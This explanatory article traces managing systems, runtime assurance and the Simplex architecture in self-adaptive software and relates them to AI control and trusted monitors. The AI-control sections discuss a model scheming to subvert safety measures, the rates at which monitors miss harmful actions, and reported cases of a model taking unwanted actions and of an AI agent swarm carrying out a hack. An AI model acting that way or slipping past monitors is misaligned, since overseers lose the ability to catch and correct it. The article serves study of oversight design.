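# From Managing Systems in Self-Adaptive Software to Trusted Monitors in AI Control

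## What are a managing system, a managed system and a trusted monitor?

A self-adaptive system is software that changes its own configuration while it runs, to keep meeting its goals when conditions change. Engineers build such a system in two parts. The managed system does the work that users want, and the managing system observes the managed system and adapts it. AI safety researchers have separately arrived at a similar division in their work on AI control, which means safety measures designed to work even if the AI model tries to subvert them. In a very common arrangement, a strong model does the work and a weaker model, called the trusted monitor, checks its actions. The developer has better reason to trust the weaker model.

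### Self-adaptive systems

Software that has to run day and night meets conditions its designers could not foresee, such as server failures, jumps in demand or a slowdown in an outside service. Traditionally, human operators handled these problems by hand, which is expensive and error-prone. Around the turn of the century, IBM started an initiative called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system. Its aim, according to *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025), was for people to set high-level goals and for computers to manage themselves accordingly.

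Researchers have no agreed definition of a self-adaptive system, as Weyns (2020) acknowledges in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*. Weyns offers two principles, which later authors have adopted. Under the external principle, a self-adaptive system handles changes and uncertainties in its environment, in itself and in its goals with little or no human intervention. An observer could check this without knowing how the system was built. Under the internal principle, the system has two distinct parts. One interacts with the environment and handles domain concerns, meaning whatever the users want from the system. The other is a feedback loop that handles adaptation concerns, which Weyns describes as "concerns about the domain concerns". In a network of battery-powered sensors, an example from Mahdavi Hezavehi, collecting the data is a domain concern, and using as little energy as possible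 to collect it is an adaptation concern.

Whether a system counts as self-adaptive depends mostly on the internal principle. Plenty of software handles change without help, including many robots and groups of cooperating software agents. Weyns does not count these as self-adaptive, because their design does not separate the part that does the work from the part that adjusts it. Any of them would qualify if someone added a feedback loop.

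The managed system is the application software. To make it adaptable, engineers have to build in probes and effectors. A probe, which Weyns also calls a sensor, is a point where the managing system reads the managed system's state. An effector, or actuator, is a point where the managing system changes something in the managed system. The managing system consists of the loop and its adaptation goals, which engineers write in a form the machine can process. For example, the goals might set a maximum failure rate and include an instruction to keep costs down.

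The managing system's loop usually follows a pattern called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern using a drone that flies missions on its own, which is the managed system. Suppose the drone is searching a field for hidden animals before the harvest, and its battery is running down.

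1. Monitor: the managing system collects readings from its probes, among them the battery charge, and stores them. In a large installation this step also involves filtering and correlating the readings, as *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026) describes, because the raw telemetry arrives in a continuous stream.
2. Analyse: it compares the readings with the goals, and settles only whether the drone should change what it is doing. The charge is low enough that the drone might crash, so it should.
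3. Plan: it works out what the change will be. The drone is to abandon the search and make a safe landing.
4. Execute: it puts the plan into effect through the effectors.

All four steps share a store called Knowledge. It holds the readings and whatever else the steps need, and the components communicate through it.

In the system that Pekaric and colleagues built, the drone's software is a set of components that exchange messages. The managing system observes which components are present and what passes between them. It acts by switching components on or off, so that a safety routine, such as flying back to the starting point, can replace the mission. A drone also carries sensors of the ordinary kind, and these are easy to confuse with probes. A camera pointed at the field serves the search. A probe reports on the drone itself, and serves the loop. (The loop may take readings of the environment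 too, such as the wind.)

Sometimes the loop will not find an acceptable plan in the time it has. Weyns therefore requires that the managing system can always either switch to a fail-safe mode, in which the managed system does less but does it safely, or refer the decision to a person. A fallback is a simpler component or safe state that takes over in this way. It is central to the safety case for the Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering. Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes a human in the loop, who carries out some of the managing system's functions, from a human on the loop, who watches the system run and steps in only when needed.

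### AI control and the trusted monitor

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced AI control in 2023. It is the study of whether developers can prevent catastrophe "even if the model is actively scheming to subvert our safety measures", in the words of a course page from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT (MAIA's *Week 5*). Alignment researchers try to give a model the right goals, while control researchers start from the possibility that this has failed and nobody has noticed. This deliberately pessimistic assumption makes a claim of safety easier to evaluate, because a developer only has to establish whether the model could do serious harm if it tried, not what goals the model has.

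People would use a model on those terms mostly because it can do work that nothing else can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In limited internal use, the same model took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor before letting staff use it again. It did not claim to have settled whether the model could be trusted. It reasoned that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so some of the checking has to go on while the model works.

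The more general reason, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Our Research Agenda*, is that current alignment methods cannot guarantee that a model's goals and actions match what people intended. "Not trusted" therefore means that the developer lacks evidence that the model is well behaved, though it may be. The developer could refuse to use the strong model and lose the work it would have done. It could give the work to a weaker model it trusts, which will often fail. Or it could have the strong model do the work and the weaker one check it. This last option relies heavily on the assumption that judging an action takes less ability than producing it.

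Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, set out the roles formally. A user gives a task $x$ to the monitored model, the strong one whose good behaviour nobody assumes. The model works through a trajectory, a sequence of actions with the output that each action produced. A hidden label $y$ equals 1 if the model pursued a malicious side task along the way and 0 if it did not. The trusted monitor $M$ reads the task and some view of the trajectory, $T'$, which need not be the whole of it, and returns a suspicion score $M(x,T')$. If the score exceeds a threshold $q_\alpha$, the trajectory goes to a human reviewer. The best monitor is the one that achieves

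$$\max_M \Pr[M(x,T')>q_\alpha \mid y=1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[M(x,T')>q_\alpha \mid y=0]\le\alpha .$$

The goal is to flag as many harmful trajectories as possible while flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of the harmless ones. The developer first decides how large an $\alpha$ its reviewers can handle, then sets the threshold by running the monitor on trajectories known to be harmless, and only then finds out how many of the harmful ones the monitor catches.

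Human time limits how much of AI agents' work people can review. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how the independent evaluator METR investigated a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). METR's small team could not read them all, so it had AI models read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. A developer that wants to monitor all of its agents every day, rather than investigate one past incident, would have to rely even more on AI for the first reading.

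An action with a high score need not go straight to a person. Ben-Levi and colleagues also list deferring, which usually means handing the step to the trusted model, and resampling, which means having the strong model produce the action again. A check that an action must pass before it takes effect is a gate, while a check that comes afterwards can only limit the damage. When SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, the monitor checked actions afterwards, though the report said a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

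*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally. These monitors may also depart from the definition, because developers often build them from their own internal models, which may be neither weak nor especially trusted. Therefore, monika_j and Hobbhahn treat "the monitor would detect misbehaviour" and "the monitor is trusted" as separate claims that each need their own evidence. Ben-Levi and colleagues simply assume that the monitor is trusted, as most work on control protocols does.

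### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss a harmful action by letting it pass, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The invented counts below illustrate how these errors interact when harm is rare.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 100 (false alarms) | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 115 | 9,905 | 10,020 |

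The false alarm rate is only 1% (100 in 10,000), but 100 of the 115 flagged cases are harmless because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. The miss rate is 25% (5 in 20), and the developer can reduce it by lowering the threshold. Suppose the lower threshold catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions but raises the false alarm rate to 5%. Reviewers would then have to open 518 cases instead of 115, which is more than 130 additional reviews for each of the three extra catches.

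False alarms are a bigger problem at the scale of a large developer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's system had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. A false alarm rate of 1% on ten million trajectories would give people 100,000 cases to review. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, which went to human teams, and many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. One way to reduce tens of millions of trajectories to a number that people can handle is to run several checks in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state, unrelated to the probes in self-adaptive software), followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

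If a monitor can stop the work, false alarms cause interruptions as well as taking up reviewers' time. The monitor OpenAI added for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less. The trade-off is the same as in the table, except that false alarms try the user's patience instead of using the reviewer's hours.

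False alarms are much easier to count than misses, because reviewers discover them when they investigate a flag and find nothing wrong. A miss produces no flag to investigate. To estimate the miss rate, a developer needs harmful actions that it already knows about, either because its own testers planted them or because someone noticed them independently. OpenAI used independently noticed incidents when it compared its monitor's flags with reports that employees had made through other channels, and it found that the monitor had flagged every reported incident. This is reassuring, but the comparison leaves out any incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed.

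The drone's managing system can make both errors too. It can land a drone that had plenty of charge left, or leave one in the air until it falls. But an engineer wrote the rule it follows, such as "land when the charge drops below this level", and other engineers can read that rule, test it at the boundary and debate whether the level is right. A learned monitor's behaviour comes from training, not from a written specification, so nobody wrote down the rule by which it turns a transcript into a score. The two cases also differ in capability. The drone's flight software is no cleverer than the loop that lands it, whereas a developer pairs a strong model with a trusted monitor because the strong model can do more. What happens to the assurance that separation gives when the monitor is learned, or when the monitored system is more capable than the monitor?

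## Why is the adaptation layer kept apart, and what makes it trustworthy?

Keeping the managing system apart gives engineers a smaller thing to examine, but they still have to examine it to know whether it is trustworthy. Separation is usually meant to make the software easier to build, understand and change, and a managing system can meet all of these goals while making bad decisions. Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) point out in *ActivFORMS* that earlier research concentrated on how a loop picks good configurations and often ignored whether the loop itself works, for instance whether the executor ever carries out a plan the planner has made.

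### Adaptation inside and outside the application

The alternative to separation is the internal approach, in which programmers write the adaptation code into the application. For example, a function that calls an outside service might wait a second after a failed call and then try another provider. This is fine for one service, and it keeps the code next to the information it needs. Problems arise when dozens of functions have their own retry rules. They may all react to the same slowdown at once, and anyone who wants to know how the application adapts has to read all of its code.

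The external approach moves the adaptation code into a managing system. Vogel and Giese (2014), in *Model-Driven Engineering of Self-Adaptive Software with EUREMA*, describe it as the typical choice for self-adaptive software. Developers can then work on either the domain logic or the adaptation while mostly ignoring the other. Parts of the adaptation loop can also be reused, since monitoring, analysing, planning and executing follow much the same pattern whether the loop adjusts servers or drones. Vogel and Giese use the separation to stack loops, so that a higher loop can adjust the one below it while both are running.

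Separation helps assurance most by letting engineers analyse the adaptation logic alone. A model checker is a program that searches the states a model can reach for any that break a stated rule. When Weyns and Iftikhar checked the managing system of a sensor network, the checker explored at most 3,158 states for any one property and took about 1.5 seconds on average. A model of the whole network, with its radios and changing traffic, would have been far larger.

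In *Do external feedback loops improve the design of self-adaptive systems?*, Weyns, Iftikhar and Söderlund (2013) ran a controlled experiment to test whether separating the adaptation layer leads to better designs. Even a clear yes would be evidence only about design quality, not about whether any particular loop is correct.

### Computational reflection

The idea is older than self-adaptive software. In *Reflecting on Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues trace it to computational reflection, which Smith proposed as a way of programming and Maes developed further in the 1980s. An ordinary program computes about something in the world, such as salaries, while a reflective program also computes about itself. Its base level does the ordinary work, and its meta-level holds and reasons about a representation of the base level. The program can inspect this representation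 (introspection) or change it (intercession). The representation is causally connected to the base level, so a change in either changes the other.

Maes wanted a clear split between the levels, and self-adaptive software keeps that split between the managed and managing systems. She also distinguished two kinds of self-representation. In procedural reflection, the running implementation serves as its own representation, so the two always match. In declarative reflection, the program keeps a separate model. Engineers can design this model for a particular purpose, such as predicting energy use, but they have to write the code that keeps it consistent with the running system.

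A model at runtime is a model that a system consults while it runs. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two directions of the causal connection between model and system. In the descriptive direction, the model changes because the system has changed, and in the prescriptive direction, the model is changed in order to change the system. A managing system needs both directions, and either can fail.

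Andersson and colleagues give the example of traffic cameras that work together to detect jams on a highway. Each camera has a self-healing subsystem with a model of what the camera depends on, including its neighbours. The subsystem regularly checks whether the neighbours respond, and if one doesn't, it removes the references to it so that the camera can keep working. The causal connection here is only "best effort", because a neighbour can fail just after it has responded. The separation is also imperfect, because the designers had to give the camera special interfaces for the subsystem to use. Andersson and colleagues consider it an open question whether self-healing can work without altering the base system at all.

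### Verifying the loop and then running it

With ActivFORMS, Weyns and Iftikhar try to show that the loop is correct before it is switched on, and to preserve that correctness while it runs. They tested the method on 15 battery-powered wireless sensors at the university in Leuven, Belgium. The sensors report temperature, occupancy and access to laboratories, and distant ones pass their data through nearer ones to a central gateway. Interference and traffic vary unpredictably. The managing system can change each sensor's transmission power and the share of its packets sent along each route. It has to keep average packet loss below 10% over 12 hours while using as little energy as possible.

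The method has four stages. In the first, engineers write the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They also specify the properties that the loop must have. For example, it must never deadlock, and if the planner decides to set the power of a particular link to 5, the executor must eventually do so. To give the loop something to interact with, the engineers add stubs, which are simple models of the probes, the effectors and the component that evaluates configurations. The model checker then tests each property, but the guarantee covers only behaviour that the stubs exercise.

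In the second stage, a virtual machine runs the verified automata directly. More commonly, a programmer translates the model into code, and if the translation contains a mistake, the proof may not apply to the running program. Direct execution avoids this problem as long as the virtual machine interprets the automata correctly. Weyns and Iftikhar tested this extensively but did not prove it. They call the virtual machine "trusted", meaning that people have evidence it will do its job reliably. Engineers need to gather that evidence only once, because the same virtual machine can run many different loops.

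The third stage takes place while the system runs. The network has 216 possible configurations at any time, and the analyser has to estimate packet loss and energy use for each. It does so by statistical model checking, which means simulating a model of the network many times and counting what happens. If $p$ is the true probability in the model and $\hat p$ is the fraction observed in $N$ runs, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

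$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are always enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of $p$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, an error of five percentage points takes 738 runs and an error of one point takes about 18,400, or 25 times as many. The tool that Weyns and Iftikhar used has a more economical way of deciding when to stop, but their timings follow the same pattern. Tightening the error from five points to one raised the average time per configuration from 8 to 204 milliseconds.

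The planner discards every configuration whose estimated packet loss is too high and chooses the one that uses the least energy from the rest. If none remain, the network falls back to maximum power, with every sensor sending its packets along all its routes. The fourth stage lets engineers add a goal or correct the loop later. They verify the new model as before, and an update manager swaps it in when no adaptation is in progress.

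Weyns and Iftikhar compared the method with two others in 12-hour runs on the real network. One used the fallback setting permanently, which is close to current practice. The other checked each configuration exhaustively instead of by simulation. Both adaptive methods had 8 minutes of each 9.5-minute cycle to verify configurations.

| Method | Mean packet loss | Mean energy use (coulombs) | Mean time to adapt |
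|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent maximum power | 2.6% | 17.2 | does not adapt |
| ActivFORMS | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| Exhaustive checking | 6.1% | 13.3 | 8 minutes |

ActivFORMS stayed well within the limit on packet loss and used about 27% less energy than running at maximum power all the time. Exhaustive checking gives more certain results for each configuration, but it covered only about 8 of the 216 before time ran out, so the choice was limited to those. In another test, Weyns and Iftikhar added a limit on delay while the network was running. Average delay fell from 18.6% of a cycle to nothing measurable, while packet loss and energy use rose slightly.

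These results are good evidence that the third stage picks sensible configurations. They provide little evidence about the first stage, because no comparison included a loop without a design-time proof. The method also excludes rare events. An error of one percentage point is tolerable when distinguishing 5% packet loss from 10%, but it would hide a failure that happens once in ten thousand runs.

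### Evidence that the system renews as it runs

In many safety-critical industries, developers must present an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a given use in a given environment. This is difficult for a self-adaptive system, because an argument about one configuration may no longer apply after the system switches to another. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called ENTRUST, in which the system updates the argument whenever it reconfigures.

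Five of its seven stages happen before the system starts running. Engineers model the managing system completely, but leave gaps in their models of the managed system and its surroundings for whatever they cannot yet know. They verify the managing system with a model checker, much as in ActivFORMS, and enter the results in a template for the argument, where some claims still lack evidence. They then assemble the managing system, again using a virtual machine that runs the verified models, and deploy it.

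The other two stages repeat while the system runs. The loop fills the gaps in the models with current readings, checks the possible configurations against the requirements and switches to the best one. It then adds the check results to the argument, completing it for the new configuration. The system keeps every version of the argument, so an auditor can look up why the system was in a particular configuration at a given time. In systems with human supervision, an operator can read the argument before approving a major change.

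Calinescu and colleagues built two systems this way. One was a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the water. For every 10 metres it travels, it has to take at least 20 accurate enough measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. If several configurations meet both requirements, it picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy and travel time. If it finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change, it has to stop. The engineers could prove before deployment that the managing system would follow the stopping rule, since this depends only on how the loop works. Whether the vehicle meets the other requirements depends on how fast the sensors are working at the time, so the loop has to check them during the mission.

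In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. The loop checked all 147 combinations of speed and active sensors, turned sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, and raised the speed to 3.2 metres per second. When the sensor recovered, the loop returned to the original configuration. Calinescu and colleagues also ran 30 experiments for each number of sensors from three to six, with costs and energy figures drawn at random. The loop always switched to a configuration that met the requirements if one existed, and stopped the vehicle if none did.

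The second system was a prototype based on the trading workflow of a European foreign exchange broker. It chose between two providers for each of six services, which makes 64 combinations. At least 90% of its runs had to succeed, and a run could take no more than 5 seconds. If it found no suitable combination within 2 seconds of a change, it skipped the order to avoid trading on stale data. Checking all the combinations took less than 2 seconds for either system. The time grows exponentially with size, though, and Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for at most hundreds of configurations.

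Both studies used simulated changes, and the people who designed the method also judged whether its assurance cases were convincing. They acknowledge that they had not yet gathered the industrial evidence a regulator would want.

### What the guarantees assume

Both methods need an explicitly specified managing system. A model checker needs an explicit model and explicit properties, and Weyns and Iftikhar restrict ActivFORMS to loops for which engineers can supply both. The engineers must also know roughly how the uncertain quantities vary, and the environment must change slowly enough for the loop to keep up.

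The methods also assume that the managed system behaves well. ENTRUST assumes that the managed system and its requirements are both correct, and leaves it to established methods to show this. Weyns and Iftikhar place systems "with entities that pursue their own goals" out of scope, because these raise separate questions of trust. Such questions arise because the managing system depends on the managed software, which, as Vogel and Giese note, designers generally expect to supply the probes and effectors. If a sensor in the Leuven network reported the wrong traffic or signal strength, even a correct loop would choose its settings from false readings. A fault might cause this occasionally, but a component that stood to gain from false readings could send them whenever they were useful, and no property in the model checker's list would rule that out.

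A runtime model can be wrong because of false readings, because it was too simple from the start, or because it lags behind events. What the engineers proved at design time still holds, so the loop never deadlocks and still carries out its plans. But Weyns and Iftikhar say that the choice of configuration is only as good as the models behind it.

Suppose the underwater vehicle's monitor had never received the information that the sensor had slowed. The model would still have contained the old rate of four measurements a second, and nothing would have triggered a new analysis. The vehicle would have kept the same configuration and, by Calinescu and colleagues' calculation, taken 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres instead of the required 20. Its assurance case would still have contained evidence that the requirement was met. The stopping rule would not have helped either, because it applies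 when the loop fails to find an acceptable configuration in time, and here the loop already had one that looked acceptable.

Engineers can catch some of these errors. The analyser in the Leuven network compares the current settings with the ones it last applied to detect adaptations that did not take effect. The underwater vehicle briefly turns on sensors it has stopped using to check whether they have recovered. Cheng and colleagues recommend separating the requirements on the adaptation process from those on the managed system, and monitoring both. The time an adaptation takes to restore good performance is a property of the adaptation process, but engineers have to measure it on the managed system. Weyns and Iftikhar add that engineers should test or simulate the whole self-adaptive system, because verifying a model cannot show that the model is accurate.

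### Classifying safety-critical adaptations

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the adaptation can do. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, call an adaptation safe if neither any configuration it can lead to nor the process of switching to it contributes to a hazard. They sort adaptations into four types by their effect on safety and by how much of the safety case (an assurance case about safety) engineers can complete in advance. Their running example is a water heater whose managing system retunes the heating element's controller. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds.

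| Type | What defines it | Water heater example | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation cannot affect safety-critical functions | A separate safety monitor closes a valve and cuts the power if the water gets too hot | Fixed; shows that the adaptation cannot interfere |
| I | Engineers define every option in advance and show it to be safe in all permitted conditions | Ten controller settings, all safe for any permitted inflow | Fixed; covers every option and the switching |
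| II | Engineers define every option in advance, but some are safe only in certain conditions | An aggressive setting that is safe only for fast inflow below 2 °C | Partly updated at runtime; shows that the conditions hold |
| III | The system generates options while running | A neural network controller that the managing system keeps modifying | Largely built at runtime; some uncertainty remains |

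The consequences of a wrong runtime model depend on the type of heater. In a Type I heater, the loop may choose a setting that wastes energy or warms the water slowly, but all ten settings are safe. In a Type II heater, a wrong model can be dangerous, because the loop might apply the aggressive setting to water that is warmer than its data suggest. The loop therefore collects inflow data over a long period before it switches, and the safety case has to explain what happens if the inflow later changes. In a Type III heater, the managing system tests each new neural network in a set of simulations before using it. Because the simulations may miss problems, it also tracks how long the outflow stays within 5% of the limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour.

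Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend the separate safety monitor for a real water heater. Like the Simplex architecture, it relies on a simple component to prevent the worst outcome. They focus mostly on the other types because such a monitor is not always feasible, for instance on a delivery robot that has to find the edge of the pavement in many cities. The classification has had little testing. The water heater is their only worked example, and they accept that some adaptations may fit none of the four types.

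Machine learning is not one of the criteria. Diemert and Weber admit that this is surprising, because learned components are hard to assure, but they argue that the role learning plays is what matters. If a learned component only chooses among the ten settings that engineers have already shown to be safe, a poor choice reduces performance but cannot overheat the water. If it invents new settings, nobody can have checked them beforehand, and the adaptation is Type III. The same reasoning would apply to a language model inside the managing system.

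## How can a simple component guard one that cannot be verified?

Diemert and Weber's separate safety monitor for the water heater works the same way whether a fixed rule, a neural network or a person adjusts the heating element. Engineers can therefore argue that the heater is safe without examining whatever makes the adjustments. This is an example of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe during operation by checking an unverified component and overriding it when necessary.

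The usual slogan for the approach, "using simplicity to control complexity", comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives two examples of components that engineers must use but cannot verify. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. In an aircraft, the flight guidance system is too complex to certify to the highest safety level, but it steers an autopilot that is certified to that level, and the flight control system as a whole must be too.

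### Sorting with an unverified program

Sha explains the principle with a program that must sort a list correctly, and preferably quickly. Suppose engineers have formally verified bubble sort, a simple but slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. They also have a much faster program, ComplexFastSort, which they have been unable to verify. To use it safely, they run the two programs in separate virtual machines and add a small verified component, which Sha calls "permute".

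ComplexFastSort can reach the list only through permute, which lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When ComplexFastSort finishes, permute goes through the list once to check that it is in order. A timer limits how long ComplexFastSort can run, based on how fast it is supposed to be. If it takes too long or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The restriction on changes matters as much as the check, because without it a program could pass the check by replacing every item with a zero.

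For 10,000 items, the check takes 9,999 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours. A good fast sort needs roughly $n\log_2 n$ comparisons, or about 133,000, so the check adds less than 8% to the work. In the worst case, bubble sort has to compare every item with every other:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}=\frac{10{,}000\times 9{,}999}{2}=49{,}995{,}000 .$$

On a computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second, the user would normally wait about 1.4 milliseconds. If ComplexFastSort failed, the wait would be about half a second plus the time on the timer.

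The proof that the output is correct uses no facts about ComplexFastSort. As Sha points out, it holds for any sorting component, including a person sorting by hand. Engineers could therefore install a more sophisticated program without redoing the proof. The proof does rely on a convenient fact about sorting, namely that checking whether a list is in order is much easier than putting it in order.

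### The Simplex architecture

In a physical system, a simple checker often cannot tell whether a command is correct. For example, a flight controller might raise the nose by two degrees for a good reason or by mistake. Sha's solution is to use an easier test, which checks whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command, so that a simple controller could keep it stable from there. The checker rejects any command that might take the system outside the margin and allows all others without establishing that they are correct.

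The Simplex architecture applies this test with three components. The advanced controller normally runs the system and performs well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller is a simpler, verified fallback. The decision module checks what the advanced controller is about to do and hands control to the baseline controller if the check fails.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the check precisely. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the baseline controller's action in $s$, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states such that

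$$R\cap U=\varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(s,\beta(s))\in R \ \text{ for every } s\in R .$$

The decision module must switch to the baseline controller whenever the advanced controller's action would take the system outside $R$. If the system starts inside $R$, it stays there, because at every step either the advanced controller's action keeps it in $R$ or the baseline controller's does. No state in $R$ is unsafe, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

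One of Phan and colleagues' test cases was a simulated rover that has to stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, and it can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance at top speed is $v^2/2a = 0.2$ metres. The required clearance, the stopping distance and a centimetre for blind spots between the sensors add up to 0.41 metres, so a rover at top speed is in the recoverable region if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away.

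Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle 0.45 metres away and the advanced controller's command is to continue at full speed. The decision module chooses between the two controllers every tenth of a second, and the rover travels 0.08 metres in that time. At the next decision it would be 0.37 metres from the obstacle, still outside the 0.2-metre limit but too close to stop before crossing it, so the baseline controller has to brake now. A decision module that checked only whether the next position was safe would let the rover get as close as 0.21 metres, and braking from there would leave it one centimetre from the obstacle. Because the rover can't stop instantly, the module has to check further ahead than the next state.

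Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify in a design of this kind:

- Protection: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that links the two.
- Timeliness: the simple component runs within its time limits.
- Fault tolerance: the simple component works correctly despite all the faults that the engineers have included in their fault model.

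In the sorting example, the virtual machines provide protection, the timer provides timeliness, and the verification of bubble sort covers fault tolerance. Timeliness is easy to underestimate in a physical system. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* presents a machine-checked proof of the Simplex pattern, written at NASA by Slagel, White and colleagues. The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box. To apply it to a particular drone, engineers have to prove that the drone starts in a safe state. They also have to prove that the drone stays safe while the advanced controller is flying, and that it is still in a state suitable for a handover whenever the monitor's condition fails. Finally, they have to prove that from any such state, the baseline controller keeps the drone safe for as long as it flies.

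In one example from Slagel and colleagues, a drone follows another and has to keep a minimum distance. The monitor reads the sensors at intervals, and the proof worked only after the researchers required each interval to be no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its top speed to its lowest.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has two software flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal controller for this aircraft, and it optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller builds on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable. Sha calls the secondary controller simple because it has low residual complexity, meaning little about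 it remains to be checked. A long program can be simple in this sense if engineers have verified it and use it unchanged.

The 777 fits the Simplex pattern only partly. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, explains in *Boeing B-777* that the flight computers enter secondary mode automatically after too many failures to support normal mode, for example when the aircraft has lost all its air data. This trigger is a loss of equipment or information, whereas a Simplex decision module reacts to a command that would take the aircraft outside a margin. The same computers calculate the commands in both modes, so the protection between the two controllers is weaker than Sha's first property suggests. In a third mode, called direct, the mainly analogue electronics that drive the actuators stop processing the computers' commands. The 777 is good evidence that engineers value an older, well-understood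 controller as a backup, but weaker evidence about checking commands.

Nuclear power plants separate the two functions more strictly. Canadian regulations require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, and the safety systems to be as isolated as possible from each other. At the Darlington plant in Ontario, the shutdown systems have 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, and the control system has more than 500,000 (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012, *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*).

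The difference comes from what each system has to do. The control system keeps a constantly changing chain reaction within safe limits while producing as much power as possible. The shutdown system mostly compares readings, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow, with fixed limits, and shuts the reactor down if one is exceeded. Once started, a shutdown normally has to run to completion, so the software needs little logic for stopping halfway. The shutdown system also doesn't need to inspect the control system's commands, because it measures the reactor's condition directly.

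Wassyng and colleagues argue that the effort of verifying software grows exponentially with its size, so the control system is far more than ten times as hard to verify as a shutdown system. Separating safety from control helps because the two systems barely interact, and physical separation makes this easy to demonstrate. Dividing a program into modules would not have the same benefit, since much of the complexity would move into the interactions between the modules. Wassyng and colleagues recommend keeping safety components separate from adaptive ones in adaptive systems too. In self-adaptive software, the safety components would form a third part, separate from both the managed system and the managing system.

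They are also wary of the word "simplicity", which they consider undefinable. They prefer "problem complexity", meaning the complexity of the simplest complete version of the task, though they admit that nobody knows how to measure this well either. A check that takes little computation at runtime can also depend on difficult analysis done beforehand. In a shutdown system, setting the limits requires elaborate calculations about the reactor before anyone writes the system's code, and whether the scientific software for these calculations is correct is a research question of its own.

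### Learning controllers and unverified fallbacks

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge once it has taken over. This is safe, but it can mean abandoning the mission. The Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues returns control to the advanced controller, a neural network, and improves it in the meantime. While the baseline controller is in charge, the network continues to propose actions. A simulation predicts the outcome of each, and a learning algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones. The network regains control when the system is far enough from the point where the decision module would have to switch again.

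Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the baseline controller had to take over in 456 of the runs. This produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested the network without a guard from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before the updates, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. They also deliberately under-trained a network for a simulated artificial pancreas, whose baseline controller can only stop the insulin pump, since it cannot remove insulin already delivered. That network proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

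These numbers measure how often the decision module would have to stop the network from taking an unrecoverable action. The safety of the guarded system does not depend on them, because the module would stop those actions however often they occurred.

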